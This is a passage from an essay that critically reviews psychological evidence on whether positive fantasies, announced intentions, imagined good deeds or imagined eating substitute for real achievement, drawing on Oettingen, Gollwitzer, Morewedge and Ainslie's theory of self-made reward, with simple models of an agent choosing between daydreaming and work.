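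In the second experiment, fifty students heard that they were about to write an essay and that the best one would earn $200. Those who imagined winning then rated themselves 2.18 out of 5 for feeling excited, enthusiastic and active, while those who imagined things going badly rated themselves 2.75. Because worry can also raise energy, the third experiment used a neutral comparison. One group imagined a week in which everything went really well, and the other wrote down whatever they thought about the coming week. The first group scored 2.27 and the second 3.00, which suggests that the positive fantasies lowered energy, rather than worry simply raising it.

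Only the third of the four experiments measured achievement. A week later, 40 of the 49 students returned to report how their week had gone. Those who had imagined an ideal week scored 5.74, compared with 6.57 for the others. The difference in energy at the first session statistically accounted for this gap.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. One question asked how the week compared with what the student had imagined, and another asked how disappointed she was. A student who had pictured a perfect week would probably answer both less favourably, even if she got as much done as everyone else. The averages are also odd for questions with a top score of 7, so the paper may misstate the scale or the figures. Given the standard deviation that Kappes and Oettingen report, an average of 6.57 would require one or two students to have had terrible weeks and the rest to have had nearly perfect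 ones.

The fourth experiment tested whether a fantasy lowers energy more when it concerns something the person wants badly. Eighty students who had not eaten or drunk for four hours ate dry, salty crackers. Half could then drink as much water as they liked. Next, each student imagined either getting an A or drinking a big glass of iced water. Among students who had drunk, blood pressure fell by 7.11 points after the fantasy about the A and by 1.62 after the fantasy about water. Among those still thirsty, it fell by 4.50 after the fantasy about water and did not change after the one about the A. The difference within the thirsty group could be chance (p = .10), but the overall pattern of larger drops after fantasies about the more pressing need was statistically reliable.

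The experiments show fairly directly that a few minutes of positive fantasy can lower energy soon afterwards, and the follow-up studies show that people with positive fantasies tend to achieve less. The claim that lower energy causes the lower achievement depends heavily on 40 students' reports of one week.

### Does the goal feel reached, or is the person just relaxed?

Kappes and Oettingen believe that fantasy lets people achieve a goal in their minds, so their energy falls as it would after a real success. If so, the mind treats the goal as reached, which would be close to fantasy substitution. But relaxation can also lower energy, as a warm bath does, without making people feel that they have reached a goal. Kappes and Oettingen accept that positive fantasies relax people, and mention that therapists use them to relax anxious children.

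The larger drop for pressing needs fits the first explanation, since an imagined drink should satisfy only someone who wants a drink. It fits the relaxation explanation almost as well, because imagining something you badly want is presumably more pleasant than imagining something you don't. The text about the A even included an instruction for students to picture themselves basking in the feeling.

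*The power of prospection* (Oettingen and Reininger, 2016) reviews two other relevant findings from Oettingen's group. In one experiment, students who had imagined winning a large sum of money chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Like people who already have plenty of money, they cared less about getting some immediately. Relaxation could perhaps also make people more patient, but this experiment is the better evidence that an imagined reward can partly satisfy a want.

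The other finding points the opposite way. Students who had fantasised about helping others through a charity were less willing to give when it asked for a lot of time, effort or money, but no less willing when it asked for little. If fantasising had made them feel they had already helped, we would expect them to be less willing to meet small requests too. The fantasies seem instead to have made the large requests look more demanding. A defender of the first explanation could reply that small requests need so little motivation that even a satisfied person agrees to them.

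Habituation is a third possibility. The Psychologist (2011), a British magazine, described an experiment in which people who imagined eating cheese became less driven to get it, though they liked it as much as before. The researchers concluded that people had grown used to the cheese by imagining it, much as they would by eating it. A student could similarly lose some of her drive to pass without feeling that she had passed.

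False beliefs probably play little part in this, since Oettingen and Reininger report that indulging in positive fantasies does not change people's expectations of success compared with other ways of thinking about a goal.

How long the effect lasts matters more in practice than which explanation is right. If a fantasy only relaxes a student, she can still start work after lunch, but if it makes her feel that she has already passed, she may not start at all. Kappes and Oettingen measured energy straight after the fantasy, and they say they did not test how much effort people would have been willing to make if a task had demanded it.

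### Could poor prospects cause the fantasies?

In four studies from 2012, summarised by Oettingen and Reininger, Kappes, Schwörer and Oettingen found that people have more positive fantasies about satisfying a need when it is stronger or has just been aroused. This held for water, company, power and meaning in life, and in some of the studies the researchers created the need themselves. The problem could therefore come before the fantasy. A student may daydream because she is lonely or behind with her work, and whatever caused that may also make her likely to fail.

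The follow-up studies give some evidence against this. People who thought their prospects were poor had less positive fantasies in the weight-loss study and in all four of Oettingen and Mayer's studies. Students who cared more about getting a job, a partner or a grade did not have more positive fantasies than those who cared less, which is a little surprising if needs produce fantasies. The hip study is the most useful, because doctors examined the patients beforehand. The condition of a patient's hip had almost no relation to their fantasies, and fantasies still predicted a slower recovery after Oettingen and Mayer adjusted for hip condition, weight and sex.

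That addresses the physical prospects of 51 patients but not their personalities. An anxious or conscientious patient might imagine more problems and also do more of her exercises, in which case her gloomy fantasies would be a sign of her diligence, not its cause. The same could be true of the women who rehearsed their temptations in the weight-loss study.

### Fewer depressive symptoms now, more later?

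*Pleasure Now, Pain Later* (Oettingen, Mayer and Portnow, 2016) reports that, in four samples, people with more positive fantasies had fewer depressive symptoms at the time (correlations between −.29 and −.43), but their symptoms then increased relative to other people's (correlations between .22 and .45). Fantasies that make people feel better at first and worse later would come close to the worry about agents that reward themselves through imagination.

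In three of the four samples, people with positive fantasies still had slightly fewer symptoms than other people at the end, even though their symptoms had increased relative to other people's. They had started with a larger advantage, which shrank. Some shrinking is inevitable, because people who feel unusually well in October will, on average, feel closer to normal by December. Oettingen, Mayer and Portnow say that they cannot rule out this effect, known as regression to the mean.

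A rough calculation shows how much it might explain. In the largest sample, fantasies correlated −.34 with symptoms at the start, and those symptoms correlated .59 with symptoms two months later. If fantasies had no effect of their own, they should correlate about −.34 × .59 = −.20 with the later symptoms. The actual correlation was −.15. The table gives the expected and actual correlations for each sample.

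| Sample | Delay | Fantasies and symptoms at the start | Fantasies and later symptoms | Later figure if fantasies do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 students | 1 month | −.30 | .16 | −.16 |
| 109 schoolchildren | 7 months | −.28 | −.09 | −.16 |
| 78 students | 6 months | −.43 | −.28 | −.16 |
| 148 students | 2 months | −.34 | −.15 | −.20 |

Only the first sample, in which 67 students returned, shows a large gap in the harmful direction. The second and fourth gaps are small, and the third goes the other way. The third study is also the one that followed students through ordinary life, beeping them eight times a day for four days. But at each beep they rated how positive their "thoughts and images" were, which could include everyday thoughts, such as what to have for lunch, as well as fantasies. The calculation ignores dropouts, and Oettingen, Mayer and Portnow defend measuring change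 directly as the least biased method. Still, there is only weak evidence for the claim that matters here, that of two equally depressed people, the one with rosier fantasies ends up worse.

The fourth study is more informative about achievement. Students with more positive fantasies studied less, and their grades improved less between the midterm and the final exam, with a correlation of −.23. This supports the earlier exam study in a larger sample. However, students with more depressive symptoms studied harder and improved more. Adjusting for depressive symptoms reduces the correlation to about −.19, so low mood may explain part of the link but probably not most of it. Both exam studies are also harder to interpret because students who do unusually well at the midterm have less room to improve.

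### Evidence from outside Oettingen's group

Oettingen worked on the weight-loss study, the four follow-ups of 2002, the energy experiments, the depression studies, and the work on needs, money and charity. According to NYU's publication list, the group was still publishing on the contrast between expectations and fantasies in 2024, when it applied the idea to vaccine hesitancy. Nearly all the direct evidence therefore reflects one group's methods and habits of analysis, including samples of 40 or 50 people and p-values that are often just below .05.

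Critics have noticed some of the weaknesses. One commenter on Progress Focused's 2016 blog post *Positive fantasies may lead to depression* attributed the depression results largely to regression to the mean. Another comment points to two 2015 posts in which James Coyne criticised Oettingen's methods and accused her of mixing science with commercial interests.

Regina Miranda of Hunter College and three colleagues ran the closest independent test of the depression result. According to the news site PsyPost, they questioned 261 students twice, about six weeks apart, and had outside raters score the fantasies instead of relying on the students' own ratings. Positive fantasies did not directly predict later depression, but they were indirectly linked to it through brooding, the habit of dwelling passively on a low mood. Because the team measured brooding only at the start, they could not tell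 whether brooding came before or after the fantasies.

Other researchers have found that people who imagine good futures tend to feel better later. Beau Gamble and colleagues asked 153 adults in New Zealand to imagine achieving their goals, and those who imagined more positive scenes were more likely to report high well-being two months later, according to the Association for Psychological Science. *Does Prospective Mental Imagery Predict Symptoms of Negative Affect and Anhedonia* reports that young people with more vivid positive images of the future later had less negative mood and less trouble feeling pleasure. In *Seeing light at the end of the tunnel*, depressed people who could picture good events vividly were more optimistic seven months later.

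These results contradict Oettingen's less directly than they seem to, because none of the three studies measured whether people worked less. Two of them concern how vividly people can picture something good, and a person can vividly picture a good future that took a lot of work. The results do count against any general claim that picturing a good future is bad for people. The direction of cause is uncertain here too. *The Relationships between Prospection, Self-Efficacy, and Depression in College Students* found that depression predicted a larger share of negative imagined events ten weeks later, but not the reverse.

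In a much larger weight-loss trial, Finch, Linde and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 349 adults to one of two programmes that differed in how they had people think about the benefits and drawbacks of losing weight. The programmes changed what people thought, but the two groups lost similar amounts of weight, both at first and after 18 months. The trial concerned beliefs about what weight loss would bring, not daydreams, so it is not a replication, but it makes a large effect of optimistic thinking on weight seem less likely.

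FORRT's *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that a formal attempt to replicate another of the group's findings failed in 2026. That finding concerned mental contrasting, in which people imagine a desired future and then the present obstacle to it. The failure does not bear directly on whether fantasies drain energy, but it is a reason not to take the group's other small studies on trust.

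Experiments by other researchers, several of them earlier than Oettingen's, give her some support. Spencer and Norem found in 1996 that people who imagined a perfect game of darts scored lower than people who imagined missing and correcting their aim. In 1981, Sherman and colleagues asked people to imagine doing very well or very badly on anagrams they were about to attempt. According to Oettingen and Mayer, those who imagined success solved fewer anagrams than those who imagined failure, but did better than them if everyone first had to say how well they expected to do.

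## Can a symbol or a statement of intent replace the achievement?

Announcing a goal can take the place of working toward it. A student who tells her friends that she will spend the weekend studying acids may already feel a little like a chemist, and then go to the beach instead of studying. This would be goal substitution, in which something other than reaching a goal relieves the tension of not having reached it. An announcement might still guard against idle fantasy, since people in the anagram experiment who imagined success did better if they first had to say how well they expected to do.

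### Lewin's unfinished tasks

The idea comes from Kurt Lewin, one of the founders of social psychology, who argued in 1926 that an intention acts much like a need. Forming an intention creates a tension that makes people notice opportunities to act, and the tension fades once they have acted. Someone who means to post a letter notices the first postbox on her way, posts the letter, and walks past the second without thinking about it. If she merely had a habit of posting letters at postboxes, using the first should have made her more inclined to use the second. Giving the letter to a friend to post also ends the tension, because her goal was to get the letter sent.

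Maria Ovsiankina, one of Lewin's students in Berlin, interrupted people halfway through small tasks (1928) and found that most of them went back to the tasks when they had the chance, even without a reward. This gave Lewin's group a way to test substitutes. If people do something else after the interruption and then don't go back, the second activity has presumably relieved the tension left by the unfinished task.

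Lissner (1933) found that a second task worked better as a substitute if it resembled the first and if it was difficult. Wera Mahler (1933) compared doing something, talking about it and only thinking about it as substitutes. Doing generally worked best, while thinking worked worst and was usually a poor substitute. Talking could be enough when the point of the task was to find an answer, since someone who has told the experimenter the answer to a riddle has little left to do.

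In *When Intentions Go Public*, Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009) draw from this work two conditions for a substitute to replace the achievement. It has to serve the broader aim behind the task, and other people have to witness it. They illustrate the first condition with a student who sets out to solve addition problems but comes to see the task as showing that she is good at maths. Subtraction problems will then do just as well.

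Modern evidence supports part of Lewin's theory. *Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025) pooled the available studies and found that people tend to return to interrupted tasks. It found no support for the better-known claim by Bluma Zeigarnik, another of Lewin's students, that people remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones. So Lissner and Mahler were probably measuring a real effect when they counted who returned to a task, but this doesn't show whether they were right about which substitutes work.

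### Collecting the signs of an identity

Being a chemist, unlike passing a chemistry course, is a goal that a person never finishes. In *Symbolic Self-Completion* (1982), Robert Wicklund and Peter Gollwitzer extended Lewin's idea to such identity goals. They proposed that people who want to be a scientist or a good parent judge their progress by the signs of that identity they have. A scientist's signs include giving lectures, advising students, owning the right equipment and telling people that she has discovered something. If she lacks one of these, or fails at something a scientist should be able to do, she feels incomplete and looks for another sign.

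Some signs take real work and others take almost none, so the theory doesn't predict that people who fall short will stop trying. After a journal rejects her paper, a scientist may learn to program, or she may add "Professor" to her email signature. Harmon-Jones and colleagues (2009) found some evidence of the second response, as professors with fewer publications and citations displayed more titles in their signatures. But this may also be because they work in places where everyone uses titles more.

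According to Gollwitzer and colleagues, earlier research found that boosting people's self-esteem does not make up for a missing sign of an identity; only another sign of that identity does. People also feel more complete when others notice their signs, and those who feel incomplete are more eager to find someone who will notice.

### Four experiments on noticed intentions

If a sign makes people feel more complete once others notice it, an intention that others notice might do the same, leaving people with less reason to carry it out. Gollwitzer and colleagues tested this in four experiments at German universities. In each, other people took notice of only some students' intentions.

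| People | Measure | Others noticed the intention | Nobody noticed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 psychology students | Days in the week on which they acted on an intention | 1.92 | 2.70 |
| 30 law students | Minutes spent on law cases | 41.5 | 45.7 |
| 29 aspiring clinical psychologists | Minutes spent watching a therapy session | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| 24 law students | How much they felt like a jurist | 4.19 | 3.10 |

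In the first experiment, students wrote down two things they intended to do for their studies in the coming week. The experimenter either read the list, supposedly to check that the student had understood the instructions, or said the page was in the questionnaire by mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, the students reported what they had done, so the result depends on their memory and honesty.

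The second experiment measured work directly. Law students rated how strongly they intended to make the best possible use of educational opportunities in law. The experimenter either looked at each student's answer and asked whether they had meant to circle it, or had them drop the anonymous form into a box. The students then had 45 minutes to work on law cases, plus time to finish the last one, and could leave whenever they liked. Those whose answers went unseen worked up to the limit on average, while those whose answers the experimenter had seen stopped about four minutes sooner.

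The third experiment included psychology students who did not want to become clinical psychologists. All the students said whether they intended to watch recordings of therapy sessions, and later got the chance to watch a 40-minute one. Those who wanted to become clinical psychologists watched for nearly five minutes less if the experimenter had studied their answer. This made no difference for students heading into other fields, which counts against the idea that inspecting the answers simply annoyed people, since annoyance should have affected everyone.

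Commitment mattered even among the aspiring clinical psychologists. Those who would probably or certainly change universities for better training watched for 39.2 minutes if nobody had noticed their intention, but only 28.0 if the experimenter had. The less committed watched for about 31 minutes either way, so being noticed apparently removed the more committed students' whole advantage. But only 13 students were in the more committed group, and the gap of about three standard deviations is implausibly large for such a slight intervention. Across all the aspiring clinical psychologists, the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = .04).

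The fourth experiment measured the feeling of success itself. Law students wrote down three intentions for their careers. Some then shared these with the experimenter and two fellow students, who were secretly his assistants, while the rest rated pictures of landscapes. Everyone then saw five pictures of a German supreme court judge, from small to large, and marked on a line beneath them how much they felt like a jurist. Students who had shared their intentions made their marks closer to the largest picture. However, talking about law with other law students may well make anyone feel more like a jurist than looking at landscapes does.

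These results come close to fantasy substitution: an easily obtained sign raised the sense of success in one experiment and lowered effort in the other three. But no experiment measured both in the same people, so the claim that feeling successful reduced their effort is an inference. The experiments also measured time spent rather than what the students learned. They included about 160 students in all and have no well-known independent replication.

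These experiments are also a poor basis for the popular advice to keep your goals to yourself. Other research finds that public commitments can help, because people want to appear consistent and expect to answer for what they said. In these experiments, the audience mostly just took note of an intention. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggest that people might avoid the harm by stating a standard others can check, or by planning exactly when they will act, but did not test either idea.

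### Imagined good deeds

None of those students had to imagine anything, but Uzma Khan and Ravi Dhar (2006) asked some people to imagine volunteering and choose between two kinds of community service. Everyone then made a hypothetical choice between a luxury and something practical. In the first study, 57.4 per cent of those who had imagined volunteering chose the luxury, compared with 27.7 per cent of the others. Psychologists call this moral licensing, because a good deed seems to give people permission to indulge themselves or behave worse afterwards. Khan and Dhar thought that the imagined deed improved people's view of themselves, which made buying a luxury feel less bad. The effect shrank when people could attribute the volunteering to outside pressure.

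Even at face value, this isn't substitution in Lewin's sense. A substitute for volunteering would make people less willing to volunteer, but Khan and Dhar's participants only became more willing to treat themselves. A result from Chatelain and colleagues (2018) is closer to substitution. They reported that merely imagining environmentally friendly behaviour made people less willing to do similar things later.

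Neither result looks secure. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, randomly picked studies from this literature and repeated them online with samples two and a half times the original size. Of the 25 findings they checked, 73 per cent had originally shown licensing, but only two (8 per cent) did in the repeats, one of them marginally. Another 20 per cent showed the reverse, with good behaviour leading to more good behaviour, including a study from Chatelain's paper. One study had people imagine volunteering and then choose between a luxury and a necessity, and its repeat did not show licensing.

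Gwiazda (2023), in *Does Induced Gratitude Reduce Moral Licensing Behavior?*, also failed to reproduce the effect with 448 adults online. Some chose a volunteer position and others chose a paint colour for their bedroom, then all chose between a handheld vacuum cleaner and designer sunglasses. Among people in a neutral mood, 26.4 per cent of those who had chosen a volunteer position picked the sunglasses, compared with 30.1 per cent of those who had chosen a paint colour. This was not an exact replication, because Gwiazda changed the products and added a writing task about mood.

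Earlier summaries of the field were more favourable. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) put the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations. But researchers tend to publish positive results. Kuper and Bott corrected for this with two methods in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* and got 0.18 and −0.05. Garvey and Bolton (2017), in *The Licensing Effect Revisited*, found licensing in a more realistic setting, but their participants had actually eaten something healthy, not just imagined it.

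The replications may have failed partly because people took part alone at a computer. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for publication bias, it estimated a licensing effect of 0.51 when somebody was clearly watching and about zero when nobody was. The 0.51 estimate could easily change, because it comes from only 11 results and 546 people, and the studies differed in many other ways.

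If the pattern holds, it suggests that people relax because they have earned a good reputation, which is a real gain. Someone known for kindness can risk being a bit less kind. People who only imagine their good deeds in private gain no reputation, and there is little sign that imagining them changes how they behave.

### Imagined eating

*Thought for Food* (Morewedge, Huh and Vosgerau, 2010) reported that imagining cheese makes people less driven to get it. In one of the paper's five experiments, people imagined eating either 30 M&Ms or three, then ate real ones. Those who had imagined 30 ate about 2 grams, while those who had imagined three ate about 4 (Live Science, *To Eat Less, Imagine Every Bite*). People who had imagined putting 30 coins into a laundry machine also ate about twice as much as those who had imagined eating 30 M&Ms, according to Scientific American.

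Imagining eating M&Ms seems to dull the appetite for them rather than make a goal feel fulfilled, though it might look like the clearest case of fantasy replacing the real thing. One sign is that imagining 30 M&Ms had this effect and imagining three did not. A goal needs to be achieved only once, so if imagining eating felt like achieving one, three should have been enough. The pattern fits habituation to real food, where the thirtieth sweet is less tempting than the third.

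The effect was also specific to the food. People who had imagined eating cheese then ate about half as much cheese as people who had imagined eating M&Ms. If imagining had made people feel that they had achieved a broader goal, such as having a snack, imagined M&Ms should have worked as well as imagined cheese. Imagining getting hold of the sweets did not reduce eating, although that is the part that most resembles achieving something. People who imagined putting 30 M&Ms into a bowl ate about 1.6 times as much as people who imagined eating them, so the effect depended on imagining the eating itself, bite by bite.

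The participants who ate fewer M&Ms didn't fail at anything. Eating fewer is a loss only for someone who was trying to eat them, and for someone on a diet it is a success. The experiments show that imagining a reward can use up some of the desire for it, and George Ainslie's theory of appetite extends this idea to rewards in general. But the experiments are not evidence that a student who imagines her exam results will feel that she has passed.

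The replication record is better here than for moral licensing, though still mixed. In 2018, Camerer and colleagues successfully repeated one of the experiments by Morewedge and colleagues (p = .0006), with a sample large enough to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original. Michele and colleagues (2019) found no significant effect among Czech students who imagined eating lentilky, a sweet much like M&Ms. *Vliv imaginace jidla na naslednou konzumaci* (2018), an earlier text of the Czech study, reports that its sample was larger than the original but that it measured imagining differently and gave no reward for taking part. In 2026, Parsons and colleagues failed to replicate a related finding from Petit and colleagues (2017), *Changing the influence of portion size on consumer behavior via imagined consumption*. People who scored higher on imagining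 the experience of eating did not choose fewer French fries. That study concerned portion choice, so the successful repeat of the original experiment should count for more.

### When a substitute spurs further effort

Imagining food usually makes people want it more. Christian and colleagues (2016) note in *Taming temptation* that imagining a treat such as a cookie often leads people to eat a real one, and they describe repeated imaginary eating as a special technique for preventing this. Carey Morewedge likewise told Live Science that "merely thinking of a food does increase our appetite". A student who briefly pictures her results may therefore want them more, and she would probably have to keep picturing them for some time before doing so reduced her interest.

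The effect of a sign or a good deed may depend largely on how people interpret it. Ayelet Fishbach and colleagues found that people tend to ease off after an action they see as progress towards a goal, but tend to do more if they see the same action as proof of their commitment. Gollwitzer and colleagues apply this to announcements. "I want to write a paper to become a great scientist" expresses commitment, and they expect it to do less harm than "I intend to write a paper, as is done by great scientists", which already claims some of the identity. Sacrifice may matter too, since a good deed that required some is harder to dismiss as a gesture. But Donnelly and colleagues, who list both explanations among several others, say that researchers don't yet understand when one good deed leads to another and when it excuses people from the next.

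The evidence that substitutes reduce effort is strongest when the substitute serves the same aim as the real achievement and someone else acknowledges it. People who fall short without such acknowledgement tend to try harder, though not always at useful work. Mahler's results suggest that imagined success will be a weak substitute for a student who daydreams alone, because nobody else acknowledges it. So if pleasant fantasies do reduce her energy, the reason is more likely to be relaxation or reduced desire than a feeling that she has already passed. This may not hold if an imagined audience can partly replace a real one.

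## Why do people not live on imagined rewards?

People can daydream at will, so someone who enjoys picturing success could do little else all day, but most people don't. George Ainslie (2013), an American psychiatrist who studies impulsive choice, argues that people can reward themselves whenever they like, but that the reward loses nearly all its value if they do. He calls this kind of reward "endogenous" because the mind produces it without a rewarding stimulus from outside.

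Behavioural psychologists traditionally held that only a few things, such as food, sex and relief from pain, are rewarding by nature, and that anything else is rewarding only because it predicts one of them. In the laboratory, a tone that stops predicting food soon loses its appeal. But a fan's devotion to a baseball team can grow for decades, although the team's results predict none of these rewards. Ainslie infers that the brain can attach reward to almost any event, including an imagined one. In a later paper, Ainslie (2017) compares such reward to a fiat currency, which a government can print without gold to back it. Such a currency holds its value only if something keeps the government from printing too much.

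### Why self-made reward runs out

Endogenous reward is limited by appetite, a readiness to be rewarded that builds up over time and that each reward uses up. Someone who nibbles all day never much enjoys dinner, and Ainslie thinks the appetites behind puzzles and fiction work similarly. Rest restores an appetite, so a person who is sick of Sudoku tonight may like it again tomorrow. Ainslie calls this temporary loss fatigue. He calls the permanent kind habituation, as when a joke stays stale after a rest because the listener still knows the punchline.

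People would get the most from their imaginations by letting appetite build, but they are impatient. Experiments with people and animals suggest that the value of a reward falls steeply over the first stretch of delay and more gently after that, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting:

V = A / (1 + kD)

In hyperbolic discounting, the present value of a reward is A/(1 + kD), where A is its value if it came at once, D is the delay, and k measures impatience. Suppose peeking at the last page of a detective novel is worth 4 to a reader, reaching it three days later by reading the whole book is worth 10, and k is 1 per day. Five days before she can peek, peeking is worth 4/6, or 0.67, and waiting is worth 10/9, or 1.11, so she plans to wait. When she has the book, peeking is worth 4 and waiting is worth only 10/4, or 2.5, so she peeks. An agent with a constant discount factor would never change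 its mind like this, because each day of delay shrinks both values by the same proportion.

A daydreamer can skip to the imagined applause at any moment. On Ainslie's account, she usually does so before she has built up enough suspense to make it very rewarding.

Ainslie uses a simple model, in which appetite builds and drains at a steady rate, to show how taking a reward too early reduces the total. Somebody who takes the reward 17 times, as soon as any appetite appears, gets 0.8 units in total. Taking it three times over the same period gives 6.3 units. If something forces her to wait, so that she takes it only twice, she gets 9.45. The model's assumptions guarantee this result. When appetite grows 1.5 times as high, the reward is 1.5 times as strong and lasts 1.5 times as long, so each reward is 2.25 times as large. Ainslie says the properties of mental appetites are largely unknown, so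 we don't know whether the appetite for a daydream grows this way.

### Cheating at solitaire

Solitaire is Ainslie's main example of how people get round their impatience. No money or reputation depends on the game, so whatever reward it gives must be endogenous. A player who is one card short of winning could make an illegal move and claim the win, and nobody would know. Players usually resist because, Ainslie argues, cheating would weaken their interest in the game. The player has built up an interest in winning by playing many games that she might have lost. If she awards herself a win, she gets a little pleasure now, but she also learns that she may well award herself the next one, so the turn of a card matters less to her.

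She cannot create this interest on demand, either. Ainslie imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers her a million dollars if physiological measurements show that she finds the next card extremely important. She would fail, even though people often come to care a great deal about equally worthless outcomes over time.

The solution is to tie self-made reward to events outside one's control. Ainslie calls these events occasions and thinks the best ones are rare and surprising. In baseball, a hit by a pitcher makes a better occasion than a hit by a fielder because it happens less often. A recorded game is duller for anyone who already knows the score because the result can't surprise them. Daydreamed events are neither rare nor surprising. A student who imagines opening her chemistry results can pass every time. If she gets bored with that, she can imagine winning a Nobel Prize instead, which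 makes passing seem ordinary.

Marks from a real examiner are better occasions for reward because the student can't decide what they will be. Ainslie therefore thinks people get most of their endogenous reward while pursuing real goals. A good mock result pleases the student more than its practical importance would justify, and this extra pleasure helps her work for an exam that would otherwise seem too distant to bother with. If she marked her own paper generously, she would spoil the pleasure, much as cheating spoils solitaire.

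However, someone who gets reward from the milestones of a real project may come to prefer the milestones to the goal. Ainslie mentions people who would rather have good grades than master a subject, and people who acquire valuables to sell but prefer acquiring them to selling them. Someone who is always nearly late may be enjoying the risk of not arriving on time. These people have a reason not to notice what they are doing, because the activity would lose much of its appeal if it stopped looking useful. A student who spends May making beautiful revision notes but learns no chemistry could therefore meet the test for fantasy substitution without daydreaming.

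### How much of the theory rests on evidence?

Hyperbolic discounting has the best support. People and animals often switch to a smaller reward as it draws near. Some evidence also suggests that a mere sign of success is rewarding. In an experiment that Ainslie describes, people chose between sums of 1 to 24 cents at delays of 2 to 64 seconds. They valued the delayed sums less, along a hyperbolic curve, even though they received all the money at the end and the delays didn't affect when they could spend it. They seem to have enjoyed the announcements for their own sake, like points in a video game. But in a similar experiment, only about half of the participants' brains showed this discounting.

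In another experiment, Christopher Hsee and colleagues let students hand in paperwork either nearby or 15 minutes' walk away, and gave them a chocolate for it. Most students walked only when the distant site had a different kind of chocolate, although they liked both kinds equally and it didn't matter which kind was at the distant site. Those who walked said they were happier than those who stayed. Ainslie takes this to mean that a practical excuse lets people give an activity importance. A simpler explanation is that people dislike sitting around but feel silly walking for no reason.

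The central claim, that imagination draws on a limited appetite which people learn not to waste, is a hypothesis. Ainslie says that he has to speculate about how small children might learn this, and he cites no experiment in which people cheated at solitaire and then enjoyed winning less. The work on imagined eating offers some support, since repeatedly imagining a food reduced people's desire for it, but food, unlike exam results, satisfies a bodily appetite. *Re-Imagining the Future* reports brain scans in which the hippocampus, which helps to construct imagined scenes, became less active when people imagined the same future event again, even though they rated the scene as more detailed. This suggests that imagined events lose their novelty, but doesn't show that they become less pleasurable.

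### What fading reward changes

In the earlier example, an endless series of five-step projects was worth 23.6 at a discount factor of 0.9, and an agent did better to imagine for ever if each step of imagining gave a constant reward above 2.36. Now suppose that imagined reward fades, so that imagining gives 10 the first time and half as much with each repetition, without ever recovering.

Each step of daydreaming postpones the whole series of projects by one step. This reduces its worth from 23.6 to 0.9 × 23.6, or about 21.3, so the delay costs about 2.36. The agent should go on daydreaming while the next daydream pays more than that. The payments are

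10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, …

The third is just worth having and the fourth is not, so the agent daydreams for three steps and then works for ever.

| Steps of daydreaming before work | Total value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23.6 |
| 1 | 31.3 |
| 2 | 33.7 |
| 3 | 33.8 |
| 4 | 32.9 |
| For ever | 18.2 |

A constant reward of 10 would have kept this agent from ever working. With fading, the same first reward costs it three steps.

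The result depends heavily on the reward from daydreaming never coming back, which Ainslie calls habituation. If the agent only tires of daydreaming, and finishing a project restores the reward in full, its best plan is to daydream twice before every project, which is worth 42.8 in total. It skips the third daydream because postponing a richer future loses more reward. It finishes a project every seven steps instead of every five, so it achieves 29 per cent less than an agent that only works, but gets far more reward. This is fantasy substitution, although the agent still spends most of its time working. If a single step of work were enough to restore the reward, the agent would alternate daydreaming with work and take twice as long to finish each project. A limited appetite for daydreaming therefore protects achievement well only if it recovers slowly or not at all.

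### Does reality correct a daydream?

Bodily needs set a firmer limit. A person who spends the afternoon imagining dinner will still be hungrier by evening. If she had come to expect dinner and none arrives, she learns from the negative prediction error not to trust that expectation. But if she knew that no dinner was coming, she has no false belief to correct, like the student who merely enjoys her daydream.

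Animals may have to learn that a reward they have in mind is not really there. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* describes how the psychologist Peter Holland taught animals that a tone meant sugar, then played the tone without sugar and made them ill. The animals had never had sugar and illness together, so the idea was that any later change in how they treated sugar must have come from the tone calling it to mind.

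Kim and Koh (2016), in *Impaired Reality Testing in Mice Lacking Phospholipase Cβ1*, repeated the procedure in mice, using a smell instead of the tone. Mice trained for three days to associate the smell with sugar later ate less sugar if they had felt sick while smelling it. After a fourth day of training, normal mice no longer ate less, though the smell still made them look for sugar. Mutant mice that serve as a model of schizophrenia continued to eat less. Kim and Koh conclude that normal mice learn to tell real sugar from the thought of it, and that the mutants learn this more slowly or not at all. The groups had only 7 to 13 mice each, and the experiment concerned nausea, so it does not show whether the thought of sugar was ever pleasant.

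Imagining a scene can change people's preferences even when they know it is imaginary. In *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019) asked people to imagine meeting someone they liked or disliked at a place they felt neutral about. People then liked the places more, especially those where they had imagined meeting someone they liked. The study found this effect in 18 people in a brain scanner and again in a preregistered replication with 30 people. Paulus, Dabas and colleagues (2022) investigated the effect further in *Simulation-based learning influences real-life attitudes*.

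The group's latest experiment tested whether such learning works through prediction errors. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues, 2025), 49 people chose repeatedly between two acquaintances. After each choice, participants read a sentence describing a scene with the chosen acquaintance, imagined it for eight seconds and rated how pleasant it was. Pleasant scenes, such as the acquaintance wishing the participant a happy birthday, came up 80 per cent of the time for some acquaintances and 30 per cent for others. The remaining scenes were neutral or unpleasant, such as the acquaintance returning a borrowed bike broken.

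Participants learned to choose the acquaintances with the pleasanter scenes, and afterwards liked them more than before. For 32 of the 49, the model that best described their choices was a standard learning rule:

new value = old value + α × (imagined reward − old value)

The part in brackets is a reward prediction error, with an imagined reward in place of a real one. If an acquaintance's value is 0.5 and the learning rate α is 0.2, imagining a pleasant scene worth 1 raises the value to 0.6. Activity in the ventral striatum, which also tracks prediction errors from real rewards, rose and fell with these errors.

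Nothing in this process checks whether the real acquaintance has become any nicer. Dabas and colleagues warn that learning without such feedback may help sustain anxiety and depression. The experiment showed only an upward bias. The less pleasant scenes didn't make people like anyone less, perhaps because many of those scenes were fairly neutral.

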